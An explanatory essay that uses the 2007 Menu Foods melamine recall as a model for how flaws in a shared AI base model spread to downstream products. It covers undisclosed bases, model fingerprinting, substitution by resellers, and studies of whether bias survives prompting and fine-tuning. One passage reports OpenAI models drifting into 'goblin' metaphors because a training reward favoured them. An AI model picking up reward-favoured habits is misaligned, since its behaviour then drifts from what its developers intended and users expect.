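# The 2007 Menu Foods recall as a precedent for failures in a shared AI model

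## What happened in the 2007 pet food recall?

The recall began on 16 March 2007, when Menu Foods, a Canadian maker of wet dog and cat food, asked shops and owners across North America to return food it had made for about 100 brands. Cats and dogs that ate it were developing kidney failure, and some had died. Menu was a contract manufacturer, meaning it made goods that other companies sold under their own names. Laboratories later found melamine, a chemical used in plastics and glues, in one of the food's ingredients, a powder sold as wheat gluten. Several competitors had bought the same powder from the same importer and also recalled food. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates pet food, ranked the recall among the most complex it had ever dealt with (FDA, 2008).

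Many AI products today are made in a similar way. One company trains a large model, and other companies build products on it and sell them under their own brands, often without telling the buyer whose model is inside. A defect in the model could then appear in many of those products, much as the bad gluten did in a hundred brands of pet food, and a customer would have little reason to connect one product's failures with another's. Congressional testimony, agency notices and a criminal case record how the fault in the pet food spread, who noticed it, how long the diagnosis took and who paid, so the comparison can be fairly exact on those points. Parts of it may fail, though, because workers at Menu mixed gluten into food according to a recipe, whereas a model acquires its behaviour through training.

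### The events

Menu first bought wheat gluten from the importer, ChemNutra of Las Vegas, in November 2006. Gluten was in short supply that year and Menu wanted another source, according to the *Written Statement of Paul K. Henderson* (2007), which Menu's chief executive gave to a House subcommittee. Menu used the new gluten from 8 November to 6 March, mostly in "cuts and gravy" food, a stew in which gluten holds the formed chunks of meat together. It stopped because owners had complained and cats had died in a feeding trial.

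On 15 March Menu told the FDA that it would recall food, and the next day it announced the recall, still without knowing what was wrong. In its first notice, Menu Foods (2007) mentioned about ten deaths and said its tests had not confirmed a causal link to its products. The FDA announced the melamine finding on 30 March. ChemNutra recalled the gluten itself on 3 April, and Menu widened its own recall on 5 and 10 April.

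Melamine and a related chemical, cyanuric acid, caused the harm by together forming crystals in the small tubes of the kidney, which damage the tissue there (Weng, Gaona and Kass, 2020, *Evaluation of a novel syndromic surveillance system*). Someone had added them to make the powder look richer in protein than it was, since the usual protein test measures nitrogen and melamine contains a lot of it.

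### The supply chain, from China to the food bowl

The least certain part of the supply chain is who made the contaminated gluten. The FDA traced all of it to a Chinese company, Xuzhou Anying Biologic Technology Development. But in an import alert, a document that tells border staff which goods they may hold, the FDA cited strong evidence that Xuzhou Anying had not made the product. The Chinese government reported that the company had bought its gluten from 25 manufacturers, and after many weeks of investigation the FDA could not identify which one had made it. American prosecutors later obtained an indictment that, according to CBS News, treated Xuzhou Anying as the manufacturer and accused it of adding the melamine.

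*Tainted Wheat Flour* (2007), a report from the American Animal Hospital Association, identified the powder sold as gluten as wheat flour with melamine in it and a false label. According to the FDA (2008), the American buyer, ChemNutra, contracted with an export broker, Suzhou Textiles, for food-grade gluten, and the broker then made a separate contract with Xuzhou Anying to supply it.

ChemNutra imported more than 800 metric tons of the gluten into the United States, in at least 13 shipments, between 6 November 2006 and 21 February 2007. The invoices totaled nearly $850,000, or about a dollar a kilogram. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri gave these figures in *Business Owners Plead Guilty to Distributing Tainted Ingredient Used in Pet Food* (2009), which announced the guilty pleas of ChemNutra and its two owners. ChemNutra said in its recall notice that it had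 sold the gluten to four customers. One was a manufacturer that had already recalled food, evidently Menu, and the other three had bought smaller amounts from January onwards. Henderson, however, named four manufacturers besides Menu: Hill's Pet Nutrition, Del Monte, Nestlé Purina and Sunshine Mills. Perhaps one of them got its gluten indirectly.

Menu, the next company in the supply chain, was the leading North American maker of wet pet food for other companies' labels and filled more than 1.1 billion containers in 2006. It relied on the certificates that came with each shipment of ChemNutra's gluten, which stated that the gluten met Menu's written specification. That specification expressly ruled out foreign material. Menu also tested every load of gluten itself, but the test was for a mould toxin, the only contaminant that had caused a wheat-related pet food recall in recent memory.

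The recall list that Menu Foods (2007) published on 10 April shows that the same product could be sold under several brands. A three-ounce can of sliced beef in gravy, date-stamped 19 December 2009, appears under seven names: Your Pet, Pet Pride, Laura Lynn, Nutriplan, Price Chopper, Publix and Winn-Dixie. The list also has thirteen varieties from Nutro, a premium brand, including Orleans Seafood Jambalaya, so paying more did not ensure that a pet's food was unaffected.

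Some companies sold pet food that Menu made and also bought ChemNutra's gluten for their own plants. On the day of Menu's recall, Purina (2007) withdrew its 5.3-ounce Mighty Dog pouches, which Menu made, and assured customers in a headline that there were "No other Purina products affected". Within weeks, Purina was also recalling food it had made itself with ChemNutra's gluten.

The brands sold the food to pet owners through supermarkets, pet shops and large general retailers in the United States, Canada and Mexico. One owner was Stephen Sundlof, the head of the FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine. In *Testimony By Stephen F. Sundlof* (2007), he told a Senate subcommittee that he was feeding his two dogs one of the foods on the recall list when his agency learned of the contamination.

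### Kansas and New Jersey, and only later Ontario

Most of the recalled food came from two American plants, in Emporia, Kansas, and Pennsauken, New Jersey, though short accounts of the recall often place the poisoned food in an Ontario factory. Menu had its headquarters in Streetsville, Ontario, and a plant there too, but its American operations were much larger. It issued its first recall notice from Emporia. For more than three weeks the recall covered only the Emporia and Pennsauken plants, because Menu believed that no other plant had received the gluten.

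Menu extended the recall to its plant in Streetsville, Ontario, on 10 April. FDA tests had found melamine in cans from the plant, so Menu checked its gluten records and found a single transfer from Emporia. Henderson said it was a quarter of one load, which Streetsville had used in December and January. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Canada now in pet food recall*, a Menu spokesman said the amount was 1% of the contaminated gluten that the company had bought. Menu had repeatedly told Royal Canin Canada, which sold a veterinary diet that Menu made, that none of the gluten had reached Canada. Royal Canin Canada's chief executive said he was "completely shocked".

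The Ontario plant was a small part of the recall. Menu knew where ChemNutra had delivered the gluten, but it overlooked a transfer between two of its own plants until an outside test revealed it. An AI company that reuses one component in several of its own systems could make the same mistake.

### How large was it?

Published figures for the recall differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

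Menu Foods alone recalled about 100 brands. Press reports on the first day listed 53 brands of dog food and 42 of cat food, the source of the often-repeated figure of 95 (a brand that sold both would count twice). By mid-April the FDA put the total for all manufacturers at more than 100. Two years later, when all the companies' recalls were known, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri put it at more than 150. Product counts are higher, and FDA documents contain both "more than 1,000" products and "over 5,300 product lines", presumably because one food in several sizes and packs makes several lines.

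Estimates of the number of containers recalled differ. HealthDay (2007) reported that Menu's first recall involved more than 60 million cans and pouches, while Weng and colleagues, looking back on the whole crisis, give more than 54 million for the United States and Canada. Menu's extensions of the recall cannot explain the gap, because they would have made the later figure larger. By either figure, the recall covered only part of Menu's output. The company was filling nearly 100 million containers a month, so 60 million is roughly a fifth of what it made in the three months that the first recall covered.

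Deaths are much harder to count because the United States had no national system for tracking them. Menu's first notice mentioned about ten, and the FDA later wrote that a manufacturer had alerted it to 14. By mid-April the agency had confirmed 16 but acknowledged that there might be many more. By 26 April it had received over 17,000 complaints, including owners' reports of about 1,950 dead cats and 2,200 dead dogs. Another figure, 424, comes from a survey of veterinary laboratories and clinics cited by Weng and colleagues. It counts animals that fell ill, including those that recovered, although it often appears in lists of death tolls.

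The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Examine the Current Pet Food Recall* (2007), the record of a hearing on 12 April, contains other estimates. One senator cited a national chain of animal hospitals for up to 39,000 sick animals. Another cited a veterinarians' network that had surveyed 1,400 of its members and estimated 1,000 to 2,000 deaths. The 16 confirmed deaths are best read as a very low minimum. The 4,150 reported deaths could be an undercount, because many owners never report a death, but they may also include animals that weren't poisoned. Cats and dogs die of kidney failure in ordinary times, and an owner who has just heard about a recall may blame the food. A toll in the thousands seems likely, but nobody can give the number with confidence.

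The recalled food made up only about 1% of the pet food on sale in the United States, according to an estimate by the Pet Food Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, which FDA officials repeated. The share was small even though the recall involved a hundred brands, because it covered only certain recipes from each brand, in certain packs, from certain months. Purina, for example, first withdrew one size of one pouch. The 1% is also a share of all pet food, including dry food, which Menu didn't make, so the recalled food's share of the wet food on sale must have been larger. Still, the number of brands shows how many labels the ingredient reached and is a poor guide to how much of the market it reached. Counting the AI products that share a model has the same limitation.

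### What a base model is, and three ways to use one

An AI model that answers questions and writes text is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts the data well. Further rounds train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Training the largest models is so expensive that few companies attempt it.

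A base model, or foundation model, is a large model that a company trains once for use in many products. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. (Engineers also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has had only its first round of training.) The provider is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others. A downstream product, such as a bank's help assistant or a tutoring app, runs on another company's base model under its own brand.

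The simplest way for a brand to build an AI assistant is to call a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers or a cloud company's. When a customer types a question, the app sends it over the internet with a system prompt, standing instructions that might set the assistant's name and tone and forbid certain subjects. The answer comes back the same way, and the brand never holds a copy of the model. Two apps with different names and manners may differ in little more than their system prompts, like the seven labels on the sliced beef.

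A brand that wants more control can download an open-weight model, whose weights the provider has published for anyone to copy and run. It can then fine-tune the model by training it further on its own examples, perhaps past conversations with customers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the brand's copy differs slightly from the model the provider released. The brand runs this copy on machines it owns or rents. The provider may never learn that the copy exists and cannot switch it off.

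A brand may also buy through a reseller. A cloud company may offer models from many providers through a single account, and a software firm may sell a finished chatbot that itself calls a third company's model. The brand then knows its immediate supplier but may not know the model's provider, much as a supermarket chain dealt with Menu and had no reason to have heard of ChemNutra. A company could use all these routes at once, in different departments, and end up in the same position as Purina in March 2007.

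With these terms in hand, each tier of the 2007 chain has a nearest counterpart in AI.

| In 2007 | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Xuzhou Anying, its unknown suppliers and ChemNutra | The people and companies that write, collect and sell training data | Providers gather much of their data themselves, from the public internet |
| Menu Foods | The provider of a base model | Training can create faults that no supplier put into the data |
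| The brands | Companies that sell downstream products | A brand can alter the model's behaviour with a system prompt or by fine-tuning |
| The shops | Resellers and app stores | A reseller often stands between the provider and the brand, where 2007 had no shop |
| Owners and their pets | Users, and other people whom the product affects | The person harmed may be the user or a stranger, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software screens |

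These matches are provisional, and the one between Menu and the provider is both the most important and the most doubtful. Menu's fault lay in an identifiable ingredient. Tests found no melamine in gluten from its other suppliers, and once Menu had traced where ChemNutra's gluten went, it could identify the affected plants and weeks and keep selling the rest of its food. A base model does not come in separate batches. Every product that calls the same version uses the same weights, including products in which nobody has yet noticed a problem. Whether a flaw in those weights shows up in each product depends on what the brand has built on top of the model.

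## How many AI products share a base model, and can buyers tell?

In March 2007, Menu Foods published a list of the products it was recalling, and pet owners learned from it that premium and supermarket foods came out of the same plants. Buyers of AI products have no such list, and only some companies name the model they build on. In one week of March 2026, outsiders identified the undisclosed base of two new models, one American and one Japanese, each from a small technical detail.

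The number of products built on each base model is harder to establish. The best public figures on open-weight models are counts of downloads and derived models, not of products.

### Composer 2

Cursor, a tool that writes and edits software (since renamed Grok Build), had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers in early 2026. Those are Bloomberg's figures, quoted in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The company had long offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 19 March it launched Composer 2 under its own name, at a tenth of what Anthropic charged for input to Claude Opus 4.6.

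Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 described "frontier-level" coding ability and did not name an outside model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor credited the improvement to "continued pretraining", which means further training of an existing model. A specialist could have guessed from that phrase that Composer 2 had a base model, but not which one.

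A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. As VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* tells it, Fynn set up a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and records what passes. One of Cursor's outgoing requests contained the name of the model it was calling: "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and 0317 looks like a date two days before the launch. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this sort of interception. Fynn thought the gap was probably an oversight, and Cursor soon closed it. (The Decoder credits Moonshot's own staff with the discovery, but VentureBeat's account is more detailed and eWeek also credits users.)

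Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time. Moonshot said it was proud to have supplied the foundation and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Whether Cursor had complied with the licence is less clear. A user on Cursor's own forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoted a clause that requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or 100 million monthly users, to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first.

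Cursor's main defence was that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest came from its own training, according to Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education. If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model, Kimi, which makes it unfair to call Composer 2 "just Kimi with a new name". But the compute figure can't show what share of Kimi's behaviour, or of its faults, remains in Composer 2. Experiments on what survives fine-tuning are a much better guide to that.

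Cursor was more open afterwards, and described the training of Composer 2 in a paper. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that Composer 2.5 was also built on Kimi K2.5, so customers who upgraded from Composer 2 kept the same base model. The newsletter also reported that Cursor has begun training new models from scratch.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten is a Japanese group with businesses in online shopping, finance and travel. In December 2025 it unveiled Rakuten AI 3.0, which it described as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, with about 700 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) (Rakuten, 2025). A government programme had paid part of the training cost, and an official from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry welcomed the model. Rakuten wrote that it had drawn on "the best models from the open source community" and added its own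 data, engineering and research. It also praised the benefits of developing models in-house. Rakuten did not name a base model in that announcement or when it released the weights to the public on 17 March 2026 (Rakuten, 2026).

Developers who publish a model's weights normally include a configuration file, because software needs it to load the model. Other developers opened Rakuten's within a day. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), a scornful article on a Taiwanese technology site, gives the most detailed account. The file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". The number of layers, 61, and the width of each, 7,168, also matched DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. On the download page, Rakuten (2026) gave the exact size as 671 billion parameters, the same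 as DeepSeek V3.

A matching configuration is good evidence of a shared base model but not proof, because it shows only that the architecture is the same, and a company with enough money could copy an architecture and train new weights. Rakuten's handling of the licence is stronger evidence. DeepSeek lets anyone modify and sell V3 if they keep its copyright notice. Rakuten's release at first left the notice out and carried a different licence in Rakuten's name. After complaints, Rakuten added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, which it would have had little reason to do if it had trained the weights itself. King of Computer Media had seen no public statement from the company. Months later, Rakuten's model description on the download page still did not mention DeepSeek.

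A Japanese AI researcher quoted in the same article recalled that Rakuten had openly described an earlier, smaller model as a development of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. So a buyer can't assume that a company that has named its base model once will do so again.

Both discoveries depended on luck. Cursor could have renamed the model in its requests, as Fynn pointed out. Rakuten was already using its model in its own services in December, and outsiders could read the configuration file only because the company released the weights three months later.

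### Identifying a model from its answers

An investigator who finds no stray file or identifier has only the model's answers to go on. Those answers are surprisingly distinctive, even when each is one word long. Bruckner (2026) showed this in *One Token Is Enough*, using 165 models reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.)

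1. Choose some trivial questions. Bruckner used ten, including a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour, a random city and the toss of a coin. He put each of them in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 combinations.
2. Ask each one many times over, usually 30, with an instruction to answer in one word. Switch off any step-by-step reasoning, so that the model gives its first answer.
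3. Count the answers. Language models are bad at being random, and each is bad in its own way. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every single time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. The 40 sets of counts together form the model's fingerprint.
4. Measure the distance between two fingerprints. For each question, take the two models' answer distributions, P and Q, and their average, M. The distance is H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the answers are. Statisticians call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model always says 42, and another says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is about 0.31. Average the result over all the questions.
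5. Compare the distance with a threshold. To check a seller's claim, take a reference fingerprint from a source you trust, such as the provider's own service, and accept the claim if the distance is small enough. To guess where an unknown model comes from, look for its nearest neighbour among known ones.

When Bruckner split one model's answers into two halves and compared them, the typical distance was 0.14, against 0.46 between different models. The check's equal error rate, where it rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with only eight, which takes roughly 120 one-word answers. Identifying a model's family is harder. The nearest neighbour belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The whole survey cost less than $35.

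These figures are good enough to test a specific suspicion, but less useful for a search without one. At a threshold that lets through 7.3% of impostors, an investigator comparing a mystery model with all 165 fingerprints would expect about a dozen false matches, so a useful match has to be much closer than the threshold. Bruckner found such a match between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, and an open-weight Qwen model made by Alibaba. The distance between them was 0.141, as close as two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding with possible innocent explanations and does not accuse Writer of anything.

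Further training can erase the fingerprint. Nvidia documents one of its Nemotron models as a descendant of Meta's Llama 3.3, yet its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. A product like Composer 2, with three quarters of its compute added after the base model, might well escape detection in the same way. The tester must also control the instructions the model receives, which a software developer who rents a model can do but a person chatting with a bank's assistant mostly can't. Bruckner also had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning outsiders can't switch off.

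Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, designed a test to identify models derived from a given base model, even after later changes. They ask the base model for a random word and add a string of characters, which a program adjusts until two chosen tokens are almost equally likely, with one slightly ahead. They repeat this for many pairs of tokens. A derived model tends to favour the same token in each pair, whereas there is no reason to expect this of an unrelated model. The team tried the test on five base models, 463 versions with further training and 230 quantized versions (copies with weights rounded to save memory). It identified most of the derived models and raised almost no false alarms. The derived models it missed tended to have lost much of their general ability.

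However, building the test requires the base model's weights. An outsider could build it for Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek V3, but only the provider could build it for a hosted model whose weights are secret.

### When the label is wrong

Some AI products don't name their base model, and others name the wrong one. Software reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, an internet address that is supposed to serve one particular model, and the customer has to trust that it does. A host can save money by substituting a smaller model or a copy with heavily rounded weights.

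Bruckner cites an earlier audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who tested 31 commercial endpoints that advertised Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers did not fit the weights Meta had published. Bruckner's own survey included 34 cases in which two hosts offered nominally the same model, and in ten of them the two fingerprints were about as far apart as those of different models can be. These mismatches needn't mean fraud, since a host may have rounded the weights with the provider's approval, or updated them. The reason hardly matters to someone trying to trace a defect, because two customers of "the same" model might see different behaviour either way.

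The problem is worse among unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the provider doesn't operate. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code that accompanies research papers and found 17 such services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. The team then bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and applied a fingerprint test to all 24 endpoints. Eleven failed.

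Some of these failures look like plain substitution. Two resellers' GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. Others are milder, such as an endpoint sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash that resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test seems fairly sound. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it flagged a genuine one as false 3% of the time and missed a false one 5% of the time. But three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, can't represent all resellers, let alone the official channels through which most large companies presumably buy.

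A model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than most commercial models. The real GPT-4o-mini and Qwen score almost the same on a test of graduate-level science, 44.6% and 42.9%, but on competition mathematics they score 14.4% and 3.3%. A customer who tested only the science would have been satisfied, much as flour containing melamine passed the usual protein test in 2007.

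Checking a model's identity is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest drop in quality in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.82% of medical licensing exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of three resellers. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the audit whether the resellers were running the right model badly or something else had interfered with the answers.

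### How concentrated is the use of base models?

Most of the good data on sharing comes from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues obtained the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover about 2.2 billion downloads. Several of them work at Hugging Face.

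Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply. By 2025 developers outside the top 20 had more than half, up from about 20%, even when Longpre and colleagues credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of its base. This is evidence that use is spread across more than two or three models, at least where the weights are open. That spread may not last, since they see signs of a new concentration around DeepSeek and Qwen. Among models less than a year old, those from Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and those from American organisations for 15.8%. Most of the remainder went to models from individuals and online communities, many of whom adapt models that others trained.

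lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, was the most downloaded publisher of new models that year, with 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of such intermediaries between the companies that train base models and the people who use them. Someone who looks only at the uploader's name will therefore think the models are more varied than they are.

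Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models on the same site to trace these layers. The tree for one version of IBM's Granite model has 147 members over five generations. IBM's original has 18 direct descendants: 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, and the rest of the family, well over a hundred models, comes from those two. The developer of a fourth-generation model might know which model it was built from without ever having dealt with IBM.

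*Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen at more than 100,000, compared with the hundred brands on Menu's list. But many of those models may have hardly any users, just as the recalled food was only about 1% of the pet food on sale despite the number of brands.

The trees are also incomplete because they depend on what uploaders choose to declare. Laufer and colleagues took each model's parentage from tags its uploader had filled in, and about a third of the models had no descriptive page. Descriptions also tend to get shorter with each generation. If an uploader leaves the parent's name out of both the tags and the description, deliberately or not, the model won't appear in its family tree. Buyers are also learning less about training data. Models whose training data was open to inspection fell from 79.3% of downloads in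 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. An old Meta model, OPT-125M, has hardly any real users but collects downloads because a popular program for running models automatically fetches it for its own tests. Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting one download per user per day and, for many of their figures, only models less than a year old. They considered OpenRouter's public rankings, which record actual requests, but rejected them because its users and selection of models are unrepresentative.

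None of this covers hosted models whose weights are secret, and these include many of the most capable ones. Providers' customer numbers would be of limited help, because Cursor, which some 50,000 businesses used, could count as a single customer of OpenAI or Anthropic. A buyer or regulator would need a map from each base model to the products that run on it, and no public map of that kind seems to exist. Bommasani and colleagues made a start with "ecosystem graphs", mentioned by Laufer and colleagues, which charted the connections of a preliminary set of 128 models.

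Menu Foods could publish its list on the first day of the recall because it had filled the cans itself and knew whose label was on each. The provider of a hosted model knows its direct customers but may not know what products those customers supply to others. Moonshot was in a worse position because it could not have listed everyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.5 and built something on it, although it could have named Cursor, with which it had an arrangement through Fireworks.

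## Does a flaw in a base model reach the products built on it?

In 2007 every can that Menu Foods filled from a contaminated lot contained melamine, whatever brand was on the label. If a base model has a flaw, every copy of its weights also carries the flaw. But the flaw is a tendency to answer certain inputs badly, so it appears only when somebody supplies one of those inputs. One product may therefore show the fault daily while another with identical weights never does.

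OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless and unusually clear case. It traces why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which was in effect a ready-made system prompt, and the "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

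The goblins came from training, in which OpenAI had rewarded the model for a good Nerdy style and the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned creatures. Although the reward applied only to Nerdy answers, goblins also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. They appeared again in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but was trained on examples containing many goblins. OpenAI suppressed them in Codex, its coding tool, with an instruction that left the model's weights unchanged. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins.

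### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. Without special instructions, a base model misplaces the decimal point 2% of the time when it calculates a child's dose of medicine from the child's weight. Three companies build assistants on this model.

- A pharmacy chain gets many questions about doses. Its system prompt tells the model to write out the arithmetic, which halves the error rate, and a separate program compares each dose with a reference table.
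- A parenting app gets fewer dose questions and has no filter.
- A bank hardly ever gets one, and its filter blocks most answers about medicine.

The rate at which customers see a wrong dose equals three numbers multiplied together: how often the flaw appears on inputs that can trigger it, the share of the product's traffic made up of those inputs, and the share of bad answers that the filters miss.

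| Invented product | Flaw rate on dose questions | Dose questions as a share of traffic | Share of bad answers that filters miss | Wrong doses shown per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy assistant | 1% | 10% | 5% | 50 |
| Parenting app | 2% | 4% | 100% | 800 |
| Bank assistant | 2% | 0.001% | 20% | 0.04 |

The pharmacy gets the largest share of dose questions but shows customers a sixteenth as many errors as the parenting app. The bank shows one wrong dose in every 25 million questions. But its copy of the model is no more reliable than the others, and that rate would quickly rise if the bank used the same model to sell health insurance and customers started asking about medicines.

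The multiplication works only if each share is measured on the relevant answers. A filter that catches 95% of bad answers in general may catch far fewer of those with the decimal mistake. If the filter is a second call to the same base model, it might well make the same mistake.

A company can estimate its own traffic and test its own filters. The flaw rate is harder to predict because it depends on how prompts and fine-tuning affect the model, and most of the relevant experiments are about those effects.

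### Products that only add instructions

A company that rents a hosted model and writes a system prompt doesn't change the weights, so one would expect the model's flaws to remain. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested this for gender stereotypes in *Bias after Prompting* (2025), using four open-weight models (two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B). Each of their 3,160 test sentences mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often the model chose that occupation for male and for female pronouns. They first gave the model only the sentence and checked which continuation it assigned a higher probability, then used a multiple-choice prompt, with or without solved examples.

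The biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a second test on question answering, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The team also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models and tasks.

A high correlation means that the bias kept its pattern, though its size may have changed. In the larger Llama model, the average gap between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the question came as a plain multiple-choice prompt. In Falcon, it fell only from 29.5% to 28.2%. So a brand's instructions might more than halve a flaw or barely change it, but the same occupations are likely to show the most bias either way.

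### Products that retrain the model

For fine-tuned models, the early evidence pointed the other way. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, for two tasks. One was identifying people's occupations from online biographies, with more than 400,000 biographies to learn from, and the other was flagging toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the stereotypes in the base model by applying a debiasing method at various strengths, adding random noise to some of the weights, or discarding the pretraining (the first and largest round of training) and starting from random weights.

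These changes to the base mostly didn't affect the finished classifier's bias, which suggests that most of that bias didn't come from the base. The classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", however strongly the team debiased the base. Across occupations, the biases of a classifier with no pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary pretrained one. The base mattered somewhat more for toxic comments, where the correlation was 0.64.

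The fine-tuning data predicted the classifier's bias better than the base model's bias did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success with women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The base model's training text and the biographies both came largely from the internet, so the classifier could learn the same stereotype from both, and removing it from the base model left it in the biographies. Balancing the biographies didn't help a pretrained classifier either, so the base model still mattered.

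Steed and colleagues studied a narrow kind of product, one that can only sort texts into categories and has many examples to learn from. An assistant that answers open questions usually keeps much more of the base model's general behaviour. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to that case with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each base on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it.

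The 12 models resembled others with the same base more than others with the same fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap completely, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The team found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned. But 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same base still differed a good deal.

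Their results also show that testing the base model alone can miss a problem. On one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero before fine-tuning (0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). After each was fine-tuned on its own data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the team swapped the data, most models still leaned in the direction their base had with its original data. The base thus influenced a bias that appeared only after fine-tuning, whereas the melamine was already in the gluten before Menu used it.

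In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked the related question of whether systems with a shared component fail the same people. Their measure divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly reject the same 1% of applicants. If both actually wrongly reject 3%, the measure is 3.

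Shared training data generally raised the measure. The team trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance from US census records. The models for each task used either the same people's records or different people's records from the same source. Accuracy was almost identical in the two conditions, but models trained on the same people's records more often failed on the same individuals. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

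Experiments with shared base models gave mixed results. In one, Bommasani and colleagues tested models on detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected the most shared failures among models adapted from CLIP, an image model, but found the most among models they had trained from scratch. They suspect that the models trained from scratch learned the peculiarities of that photo collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models adapted from it.

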